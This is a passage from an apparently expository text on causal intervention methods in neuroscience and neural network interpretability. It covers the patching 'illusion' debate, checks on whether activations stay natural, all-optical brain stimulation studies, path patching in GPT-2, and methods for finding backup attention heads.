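Normally h₃ carries the signal. h₁ varies with x but is *disconnected* from the output, while h₂ affects the output but is *dormant*, meaning its value doesn't vary between natural inputs. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and y becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a researcher would expect if the direction carried the signal. But the patch takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

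Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in which of the two names came first, and patched activations at the last word to make the model give the wrong name. They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. From the MLP direction, they then removed the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero, which cannot affect the model's output. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

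| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

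Removing the part that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, but little of the residual stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that such a direction need not reflect anything the model learned.

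They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention depends heavily on the disconnected part. ROME could therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to editing.

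In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", mainly because the test would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, they split the direction of h₃ into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder changes y from 1 to 1.8, while patching along the full direction changes it to 5, so the genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

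This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than 1 and expect rescaling it to length 1 to make the apparent illusion worse. But the patch formula requires a direction of length 1, and patching along the rescaled remainder gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The test still can't distinguish genuine from misleading directions in this network, because the remainder of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units' axes can exchange their roles. They argue that doing the same in a real transformer would mean mixing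 the activations of separate components.

More generally, Wu and colleagues argue that natural inputs vary along directions that later weights partly ignore, so a direction that describes this variation will often have a disconnected part. They also object to the evidence from language models. Patching along the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure, and a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving it is a large effect for one component, because several components usually carry the same signal. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues think such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which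 used new names and sentences for testing.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got similar success rates, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the layer 8 MLP normally passes little information about the order of the names to later layers. Makelov and colleagues add that its hidden activations do differ between the two orders, but mainly along the disconnected part of the trained direction. The two groups disagree mainly about what to call a direction in this MLP that still has an effect when patched. The effect is real, and "illusion" is misleading if the claim is only that patching along the direction shifts the logits. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model normally uses the direction to keep track of the names. The best evidence against this is the whole-layer patch, which doesn't depend on the disputed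 way of splitting the direction.

### Checks on naturalness

One check is to measure how far an intervention has moved activity from recorded states. *Mahalanobis distance* does this in standard deviations while allowing for correlations. For two units with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the distance d of the state (a, b) is given by

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the correlation ρ between two units is 0.9, the state (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the mean, and (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Checking each unit separately would miss this difference, because each unit is two standard deviations from its mean in both states.

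Nadaf (2026) includes this check in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patches that land far from recorded activity, then classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The flag is useful, but the classification is doubtful, because patching an important component should have a large effect, and a patch with a small effect on the tested inputs may have a large one on others. Grant and colleagues suggest a more careful test. They estimate the natural surface from the recorded states nearest to the patched one, isolate the part of the patch that leaves this surface, and add that part to many natural states to see whether the output changes. This test still covers only the contexts the researcher tries.

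The network may never reach a state even if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the natural states is small. For example, if the natural states form a ring, the network never reaches the centre of the ring, although the distance there is 0.

Small interventions keep activity closer to where it started, so they are safer than experiments that multiply a feature's activation by up to 15, an example Grant and colleagues mention. But even a small intervention can open a hidden pathway. In the small network, lowering A from 1 to 0.99 while x is 1 raises C from 0 to 0.01, and Y doesn't change. Varying the size of an intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues do with their dose scale, can reveal a pathway that opens abruptly, but C's contribution rises smoothly from zero, so there is no jump to detect. In brains, a small intervention also has a small effect, which is harder to distinguish from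 noise.

Taking values from real inputs avoids the extreme values that zero ablation can produce, and patterned optical stimulation may bring brain experiments closer to natural activity, but neither makes the whole state natural. For example, A is often 1, but never when x is 0, so setting it to 1 while x is 0 creates a state the network never reaches. Even patching h₃, the genuine direction in Makelov and colleagues' example, gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are always equal on natural inputs.

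Replacing every activation with its value from another input would guarantee a natural joint state, but it would amount to running the network on that other input and would not show which component mattered. To separate one component's contribution from the others', researchers have to break some of the correlations that hold in natural states. In the small network, A and B are equal in both natural states, so any intervention that separates their effects must create a third state.

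## Recording neighbouring neurons while perturbing a brain

An experimenter who silences A in the small network while x is 1, and also records C, will see C rise as A falls. This suggests that C is compensating. Recording the rest of a network during an intervention can reveal secondary changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

### How an all-optical experiment works

In brains, the most precise way to do this uses light for both jobs. An *all-optical* experiment has four steps:

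1. *Express two proteins.* Besides the light-sensitive channel used in optogenetics, the neurons receive a calcium indicator, which glows more brightly when calcium enters a firing cell. The two respond to different colours of light, so that imaging a neuron shouldn't also excite it.
2. *Learn the normal responses.* The experimenters image the neurons while the animal watches a set of stimuli, and work out each neuron's *tuning*, meaning which stimuli it responds to and how strongly.
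3. *Stimulate chosen neurons.* They use a two-photon laser, which excites the channel only where two photons arrive almost together, mostly at the focus of the beam. To reach several neurons at once, they shape the beam into a hologram with a bright spot on each.
4. *Image the other neurons throughout.* They then compare these neurons' activity with their activity when the target was not stimulated.

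The images include the target neuron, so experimenters can check whether the intervention worked. It often fails. In *Functional networks of inhibitory neurons orchestrate synchrony in the hippocampus* (2024), Bocchio, Vorobyev and colleagues aimed light at 149 inhibitory neurons, ten times each, and only 433 of the 1,490 attempts produced a clear response in the target. In control mice without the light-sensitive channel, 8% of attempts appeared to succeed by chance.

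### What one neuron does to its neighbours

Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, used this method to test whether neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex that respond to similar stimuli amplify each other's activity or compete. These neurons have more and stronger excitatory connections with each other, which suggests amplification. But some theories of vision predict competition, because several neurons carrying the same information are redundant.

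The researchers first measured tuning with moving gratings, then showed faint gratings while stimulating one excitatory neuron at a time. In separate recordings from nine cells in anaesthetised mice, the light added about six spikes in a quarter of a second. During the experiment itself, the target's activity stayed slightly below its response to its favourite grating, so the value they imposed was one that the neuron could reach naturally. On other trials they aimed the laser at *control sites*, places with no light-sensitive cell. For each pair of a stimulated neuron and a neighbour, they calculated

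influence = average of (r − r_control) / s

where r is the neighbour's response on a trial with stimulation, r_control is its average response to the same grating when the laser hit a control site, and s is the standard deviation of the difference from trial to trial.

Chettih and Harvey stimulated 518 neurons and measured 153,689 pairs. The typical influence, after allowing for noise, was about 2.1% of a neighbour's trial-to-trial variability. Averaging over n trials leaves noise of about 1/√n of that variability, which is 7% for 200 trials, more than three times the effect. They estimate that they would have needed about 2,500 trials per pair for the signal to be as large as the noise, and they had 150 to 200. The experiment can therefore show how influence varies across thousands of pairs, but not how one particular neuron affects another.

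On average, stimulating an excitatory neuron slightly suppressed the others. Neighbours less than 70 micrometres away tended to become more active, suppression was greatest at around 110 micrometres, and excitation and suppression balanced beyond 300 micrometres. At every distance, similarly tuned neurons suppressed each other more than differently tuned ones did, although a small group of pairs whose activity was very strongly correlated tended to excite each other. When the grating matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, a decoder reading the other neurons became about 2% worse at identifying the grating's orientation.

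Recording alone would have been misleading here, because two neurons that respond to the same gratings have positively correlated activity, yet one usually reduces the activity of the other. Noise correlations were a better guide to influence between nearby neurons, but had little relation to it between distant ones. Chettih and Harvey suggest that the correlations between distant neurons may come from shared inputs, an explanation also raised in the debate over choice probability.

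An excitatory neuron can suppress another by exciting an inhibitory neuron that connects to it. Suppose that one unit of activity in neuron P adds 0.1 to neuron Q directly, and also adds 0.5 to an inhibitory neuron, each unit of which subtracts 0.4 from Q. The total influence of P on Q is

0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.1

so P suppresses Q even though their direct connection is excitatory. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* simulates Chettih and Harvey's experiment in a network that learns both kinds of connection, and inhibition matched to the neurons' tuning makes similar neurons compete. The opposite can happen when researchers stimulate an inhibitory neuron. In the hippocampus, Bocchio and colleagues found 39 neurons that became more active and only 23 that became less active. They think that the stimulated cells were quieting other inhibitory neurons.

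### Suppression or widespread excitation?

Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, stimulated single excitatory neurons in the same layers of the same area, but reported that about 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. The extra activity was concentrated within about 100 micrometres of the target but also reached neurons across the field of view. A decoder using the other neurons' activity correctly identified the stimulated neuron, out of up to ten targets, on about 60% of trials, compared with 10 to 25% by chance.

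| | Chettih and Harvey | Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the mice were doing | Watching faint gratings | Resting quietly, with no visual stimulus |
| Neurons stimulated | 518 | 54, in 6 mice and 16 experiments |
| Spikes added | About 6 in 250 milliseconds | Mostly 1 to 7 in 132 milliseconds |
| Neighbour's activity compared with | Trials aimed at a control site | The same neuron's activity just before stimulation |
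| Measure of the effect | Average change across all pairs | Share of neurons with a significant change |
| Main result | Slight suppression on average | Excitation of about 15%, suppression of under 1% |

The numbers of added spikes are similar, so a stronger stimulus is unlikely to explain the difference. Differences in the measures explain part of it. Ribeiro and colleagues say they probably missed many suppressed neurons because a neuron that rarely fires has little room to fire less. Chettih and Harvey also found excitation close to the target, where Ribeiro and colleagues found most of their excited neurons.

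But the effects also differ in size, so different ways of counting can't by themselves explain why the results differ. With 100 to 150 trials per target, a neuron's activity had to change by roughly a quarter of its trial-to-trial standard deviation to count as significant. If the true effects had been as small as Chettih and Harvey's 0.021, only about 2.5% of neurons should have passed the test for an increase, nearly all by chance. Instead, 1,221 of 8,977 (13.6%) passed.

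The baselines may matter more. Subtracting the response at control sites removes anything that the laser does regardless of its target, such as startling the animal or weakly exciting cells above and below. Comparing a neuron with its own activity just before the stimulation leaves those effects in. A general reaction to the laser could therefore have added to Ribeiro and colleagues' count of excited neurons, but it could hardly have produced the whole pattern. Such a reaction wouldn't reveal which neuron had been stimulated or be strongest near the target, and they also found that the neighbours' response grew with the number of spikes in the target.

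The other obvious possible explanation is the state of the cortex. A grating drives many excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so a few extra spikes from one cell reach a circuit that is already active, whereas the mice in the newer study were resting. Ribeiro and colleagues propose that the resting cortex operates near a *critical point*, at which each spike causes on average about one more, so a small disturbance can spread widely without growing out of control. In their simulation of 90,000 units, the number of other units that a unit excited near the critical point was unrelated to the number it excited when the same connections were weaker. A neuron's influence would then depend on the state of the network as well as its wiring. But all the simulated units were excitatory, so the simulation can't explain why Chettih and Harvey found suppression.

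Other work suggests that both results could come from one circuit. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* describes how researchers stimulated more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons in the visual cortex of 15 mice without showing the mice anything. The effect on matching activity in the surrounding neurons reversed with the size of the group. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used models to show how influence depends on patterns of connection, partly to make sense of contradictory experiments. The brain area may matter too, since *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* reports differences between two areas mapped in the same mice.

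The difference in state seems the most likely main cause, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that. A better test would stimulate the same neurons in the same mice with and without a grating, include control sites in both conditions, and analyse the results both ways. In the terms used for activation patching, this test would measure the interaction between the stimulated neuron and the state of the rest of the cortex.

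### A map of influence in the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that researchers can identify each one by name, and they have mapped its synapses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, could therefore compare the measured influence of one neuron on another with a wiring diagram. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one head neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and imaged the others. Across the worms, they recorded 186 of the head's 188 neurons and tested 23,433 ordered pairs, about two-thirds of those possible.

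The researchers called a pair *functionally connected* if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by a strict statistical standard. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met this standard. Many of the others were undecided, because the researchers also required positive evidence before calling a pair unconnected. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

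Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the wiring diagram, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs met the standard for being functionally unconnected. Comparing these results with direct synapses alone is not quite fair, because the experiment measured the combined effect of all routes between two neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the wiring diagram, estimating the sign of each synapse from the genes that the neurons express, and stimulated the same neurons in the simulation.

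The simulation identified some of the strong influences, but overall its predictions had a negative R², meaning they matched the measured responses worse than using the same average value for every pair would have. Fitting the strengths and signs of the synapses to the data helped, but agreement remained poor. The simulation might be wrong about other things, such as how quickly neurons respond, so its failure doesn't by itself show that the diagram lacks important connections.

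The evidence from mutant worms is stronger. Neurons can also communicate by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to cells with the right receptors. A diagram of synapses doesn't show this signalling. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that impairs neuropeptide release, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses better, though still poorly. A neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses, affected three types of neuron strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 other pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants.

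The measured influences also predicted which neurons' activity would be correlated in undisturbed worms, and did so better than the wiring diagram or the simulation built from it. (The best prediction came from a model that drove only six neurons, which the researchers chose because they gave the best match, so its advantage is somewhat overstated.) This is some evidence that the stimulation revealed routes that worms also use without it. But the worms were immobilised, and even when free to move, the modified strain crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed. Stimulating neurons one at a time also can't reveal effects that require two of them to act together.

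### From one area to another

Most holographic microscopes can reach only a millimetre or two of cortex, so they can measure a neuron's effect on its neighbours but not on other areas. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, describe an instrument that stimulates neurons within a square millimetre while imaging anywhere within a field five millimetres across. They later added a scanner that extended the area they could stimulate about tenfold.

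In one test, researchers stimulated groups of 3 to 20 neurons in LM, a visual area beside the primary visual cortex. They trained a decoder to identify which of two groups they had stimulated, using the activity of other neurons. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Neurons available to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All imaged neurons | 88% |
| All except the stimulated ones | 73% |
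| Only neurons outside LM | 65% |

The pattern imposed on LM therefore had specific effects on other areas, and shared input can't explain the relationship because the experimenters chose the pattern. The test included only four sessions in two mice. Like a probe in a language model, it shows only that the other areas received the information, not that they used it.

### Recording during inactivation and after a lesion

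Other researchers record with electrodes while silencing or destroying tissue, so they can look for effects elsewhere in the brain that they could only infer from a behavioural test. Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, trained two macaques to pick food pellets out of a narrow slot with either hand. They recorded from neurons on both sides of the brain in the ventral premotor cortex, which helps to control grasping. Then they injected muscimol into the hand region of the left motor cortex and kept recording from the same neurons.

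Half an hour after the injection, the monkeys were clumsy with the right hand but could still complete some trials. After three hours they couldn't do the task with that hand at all, and by the next day they had recovered. In 13 such experiments, premotor activity changed markedly on both sides of the brain. The changes differed from neuron to neuron and also occurred when the monkeys used the unaffected hand. This last result helps rule out clumsiness as the explanation, since a clumsy movement would alter premotor activity even if the two areas had no connection.

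The count of changed neurons is probably too low, because Moreau-Debord and colleagues discarded any neuron that disappeared from the recording or first appeared after the injection, to avoid mistaking one cell for another. Interpreting the changes is harder, because they might be compensation or remote disruption, and both would appear as a change in firing. The researchers doubt that such early changes contribute much to movement.

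Muscimol wears off within a day, so researchers need a lesion to follow slower adjustments. But surgery can dislodge the electrodes, and researchers then can't tell whether they are still recording the same population of neurons. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, avoid this by making the lesion with the recording electrodes. They pass a current of 150 microamperes between two neighbouring electrodes of an implanted array, then reconnect the recording equipment within minutes. They made 14 such lesions in two awake macaques, with currents lasting 30 to 50 seconds. In a pig, one minute of the same current damaged a cone of tissue 3.5 millimetres wide at the surface and about 2 millimetres deep. The lesion has to be where the array is, so the method is better for studying how surviving neighbours adjust than for studying distant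 areas.

Brain scans cover those distant areas, but in less detail. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021), in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, review studies that scanned monkeys before and after lesions. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and researchers often summarise the scans by how strongly the signals from two regions correlate at rest. They call this "functional connectivity", but unlike the connections in the worm atlas, it doesn't measure influence. In two monkeys, a lesion of the lateral prefrontal cortex on one side disrupted the correlations among frontal regions, which were close to normal again eight weeks later. After a second lesion on the other side, the correlations stayed disrupted. Cutting the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres barely changed the correlations between them, but also cutting a smaller bundle reduced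 those correlations drastically. Similarly, losing either of the two eye-movement routes was much less serious than losing both.

Recordings can also show that brain activity remains altered after an animal's behaviour has recovered. In the songbird study described earlier, HVC lost an input and its activity returned to its old pattern within days. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, disturbed HVC for much longer. They gave some of its inhibitory neurons a toxin that stops them from releasing transmitter, so these cells still fired but could no longer affect others. The birds' songs began to deteriorate within 2 to 5 days and had lost all resemblance to the originals by day 10. They started to re-form after 40 to 50 days and closely matched the originals by about day 70.

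Some electrical abnormalities in HVC faded as the song returned. But on day 70 its neurons still fired much less at night than those of control birds, and activity in the next area along the song pathway remained too high. Torok and colleagues conclude that the circuit found a new way to produce the old song. Their evidence is indirect, because they made these recordings at night, when the birds weren't singing. HVC might be abnormal at rest and still produce its old pattern during song. The recordings do show that a bird with a normal song can have an abnormal HVC.

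### Light that reaches the wrong neurons

A focused laser can excite cells other than its target. In *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo*, Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2026) note that a neuron may respond to light aimed 5 to 15 micrometres to its side, or 20 to 50 micrometres above or below it. This happens because the bright spot has some width and the light-sensitive protein spreads from the cell body into nearby branches. On the new mesoscope, the spot is about 9 micrometres wide, but neurons responded over a region 23 to 38 micrometres wide and 35 to 77 micrometres deep, depending on the conditions.

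If the light excites a second neuron, the experimenter attributes the effects of both to the first. Chettih and Harvey reduced this risk by putting the channel in only a few dozen neurons per field of view and excluding neighbours within 25 micrometres of the target. They also found that the tuning of other neurons near the target didn't predict its apparent influence, which is good evidence that the competition they found came from the intended neurons.

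Triplett and colleagues correct the aim instead. They first direct light at a grid of points around every neuron and record which points excite it. For each stimulation they then choose the points that maximise

(total response of the intended neurons) − (total response of all the others)

The best place to aim is often off-centre, on the side of the target away from its neighbours. In simulations with 10 to 50 targets, this reduced the number of unintended neurons per target from about 0.4 to 0.2. Mapping 500 neurons took less than four minutes and adjusting a pattern took under 0.6 seconds, fast enough to use during an experiment. An earlier method from some of the same researchers was slower, and they had tested it only in simulations based on recordings from brain slices. They report that the new method also worked in the hippocampus of awake mice. It can't avoid every unintended neuron,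 particularly where neurons are tightly packed, and it can't steer light away from cells that don't appear in the images.

### Slow indicators, missing neurons and mixed routes

A signal can cross a synapse in a few milliseconds, but calcium indicators brighten and fade much more slowly, and the camera adds its own delay. The mesoscope experiment took 4.5 images per second, so a direct response and one that had passed through several other neurons could easily appear in the same image. Processing can blur the timing further. In Ribeiro and colleagues' data, the decoder appeared to identify the stimulated neuron slightly before the light came on, which they attribute to averaging over time and to software that removes noise by comparing neighbouring images.

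Most of the network is also unrecorded. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that they imaged about 5% of the neurons in the area around each target, so the 23 or so that responded would correspond to more than 450 in all. An unrecorded neuron may carry the influence from one recorded neuron to another, and imaging only those two will not reveal its role.

For these reasons, an influence experiment measures the combined effect of all routes from one neuron to another. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, where the connections are known, only about 16% of the neurons that responded to a target had a direct connection from it. In the worm, the shortest route through the wiring diagram between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. The measurement lasted 30 seconds, long enough for signals to travel round the network many times.

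In a linear network like the one described earlier, researchers could separate the routes by calculation. If R is the table of total influences, the table of direct connections is

W = I − R⁻¹

This requires measuring every neuron's influence on every other, and inverting R can greatly magnify small measurement errors. Randi and colleagues mention calculating direct connections from their atlas but think it might need cleaner measurements than theirs. Real neurons also aren't linear, so W would describe only the state in which the researchers measured R.

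The other way to separate the routes is by experiment. A rise in C when A falls suggests that C is keeping Y at 1, but if B also rose, it would be just as plausible a cause. To test whether C is responsible, the experimenter has to silence A while holding C at 0 and see whether Y falls. In a brain, this would mean identifying every neuron that responds to the first intervention, including those the microscope can't image, and keeping each one at its normal activity from moment to moment.

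## Reading and freezing other components while intervening on a neural network

In an artificial network, the same experiment takes a few lines of code. A researcher can save every activation in every run and hold any set of components at values from an earlier run. Holding other components fixed during an intervention is called *freezing*. Wang and colleagues use the word for keeping a component at the activation it had on the same prompt before the intervention, so that the component can't respond to the change.

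In the small network, with x at 1, the possible experiments on A and C give:

| Experiment | A | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Freeze C at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A and freeze C at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A alone is ablated, C rises, and this rise keeps Y at 1. We know this because Y falls to 0 when C is also frozen (last row). Freezing C can't have caused the fall by itself, since without the ablation it would only hold C at the value it already had.

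So the total effect of ablating A is 0 and its direct effect is 1, and C's response accounts for the difference. Someone who wants to delete A from the network needs the total effect, while the direct effect measures what A supplies in normal operation.

Freezing also creates a state that no input produces. When x is 1 and A is 0, C's equation gives 1, but freezing holds C at 0. Ablating A alone also produces an unnatural state. In a language model, the frozen state may be contradictory, with one head supplying a name from another prompt while the frozen heads still carry the original names. The tests for off-distribution states therefore apply to frozen runs too.

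Freezing too many components can also hide a real contribution. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing the name movers would make the S-inhibition heads look nearly irrelevant. A researcher therefore has to choose which routes to block.

### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect of one component, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The version that Wang and colleagues used has four steps:

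1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with different names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the second prompt and freezing every other head at its original value. Let the MLP layers and normalisation respond.
3. During this run, save the value that the receiver would compute from its altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to this saved value and letting everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path.

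This takes four runs. The effect is "direct" only in that it reaches the receiver without passing through another attention head. It can still pass through MLP layers, because the procedure doesn't freeze them.

The method picked out the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, when the receiver was the final residual stream. It picked out four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, when the receivers were the name movers' queries. The researchers then patched all four paths together and measured the name movers' attention, which shifted from the correct name towards the first mention of the repeated one. They therefore called the four earlier heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name.

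The researchers tested what information these heads pass on by replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts that reversed the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both.

| Position | Identity | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.77 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Position matters more than identity. Reversing both made the name movers attend to the wrong name and copy it. The logits measure how much the behaviour changed, and the attention shows the mechanism behind the change.

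Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can also distinguish two arrangements of components P and Q that ordinary patching can't. In one, P affects the output only through Q. In the other, P affects the output directly, while Q receives P's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of paths. They write out the network's equation in full and treat each appearance of the input as a separate variable. For the small network this gives

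Y = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₃)

where x₁ reaches the output through A, x₂ reaches it through C, and x₃ passes through A and then C. Normally all three are equal. If the original input is 1 and the alternative is 0, changing them separately gives:

| Changed to 0 | Route | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1 |
| x₁ | x → A → Y | 0 |
| x₃ | x → A → C → Y | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | Both routes through A | 1 |
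| x₂ | x → C → Y | 1 |

Removing A's signal lowers Y by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through C, so the two effects cancel. Changing x₁ alone is equivalent to ablating A with C frozen. A then has two values at once, 0 for the output and 1 for C, which cannot happen in an ordinary run.

Researchers can use the same equation to test a claim about which paths matter. They give those paths the original input and all the others the alternative. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change. In the small network, the claim that only x → A → Y matters passes whichever input is the original. The false claim that only x → C → Y matters also passes when the original input is 1 and the alternative is 0, because A is then 0 and C takes over. It fails only when the inputs are swapped, so researchers need to test each pair of inputs in both directions.

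### Testing an account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this test on a well-known explanation of how a transformer continues repeated text. When a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the explanation is that a first-layer head has already marked "Sally" as the word that followed "Aunt", and an *induction head* in the second layer finds the mark and copies "Sally".

The researchers studied a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. A claim scored 0% if it did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% if it reproduced the model's error on every token. The paths in the simple explanation scored only 28.2%. Adding paths through which first-layer heads pass on information about the current token raised the score to 48.6%, and including a few preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%.

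They then looked for individual tokens on which the reduced model did worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport". This suggested that one of the two induction heads also makes the model more likely to predict earlier tokens again, regardless of what came before them. Including the paths for this second function brought the score to 73.5%. The familiar explanation was therefore incomplete even for a very small model.

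A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested inputs, but not that they are the only paths involved. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority reproduces the result perfectly even though the others vote too.

The result also depends on the choice of alternative input. In another experiment, the researchers prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", and it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they gave head 5.6 its value from a prompt in which noise had corrupted the number, but was 88.0% when the value came from a prompt with a different real number. The researchers suspect that the head helps to recognise that the token is a number, whichever number it is. Noise disrupts this function. Substituting another number leaves it intact, and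 so isolates the heads that depend on the number's value.

### Searching for hidden backups

A researcher can freeze C only after suspecting it. Reading every activation produces many suspects, because most later components change at least slightly after an ablation, whether or not the change affects the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a *primary set* of components. The score of a candidate u is

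score(u) = (size of u's effect after removing the primary set) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

The effect is the change in all the logits. Its size is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and then averaged over prompts. An effect that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has size 0, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

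In the small network, if A is the primary set and the effect size is the squared change in Y, then C scores 1 and B scores 0. Ablating C doesn't change Y while A is present, but lowers it from 1 to 0 once A is gone. Ablating B doesn't change Y in either case.

For n candidates, the method needs 2n + 2 forward passes over the prompts. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so it needs 284 passes. With 48 prompts, the calculation took 5.7 seconds on one GPU, and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

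Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single units in the intact model can't always find a backup. Their argument amounts to a network with

Y = A + (1 − A)D

where A and D are both 1, and a third component, N, is also 1 but has no effect on anything. Ablating D leaves Y at 1, and so does ablating N. Small changes to D don't matter either, because D is multiplied by 1 − A, which is 0. D and N therefore have the same activation, the same effect when ablated and the same (zero) influence on the output when changed slightly. Any score based only on these measurements must rank them equally. But after A is removed, Y equals D, and ablating D lowers it to 0.

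C is easier to find than D because raising C in the intact network raises Y. The proof also covers only measurements of one unit at a time. Anyone who could read the equation would see that D can replace A.

### The backups in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI task. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

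They then ranked the 141 other heads and measured how well each ranking separated the backups from the rest, using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Choice probability is the same statistic applied to spike counts.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best measurement in the intact model | 0.665 |
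| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the size of the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 on average |

The other sets of heads did similar damage to the behaviour and came from similar depths in the model, so the recovery depends on which heads are removed. Freezing normalisation improved the ranking mainly by reducing apparent growth in heads that were not backups.

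The comparison with the intact model is somewhat unfair, because the backup labels come from effects measured after ablating the name movers, which favours any method that also removes them. A ranking by the growth in each head's direct contribution, which is closest to how Wang and colleagues chose the labels, reached an AUC of 0.971. AUC can also look high when there are few backups. Average precision depends more on the top of the list, and on that measure the method scored 0.557 and the best intact-model measurement 0.098.

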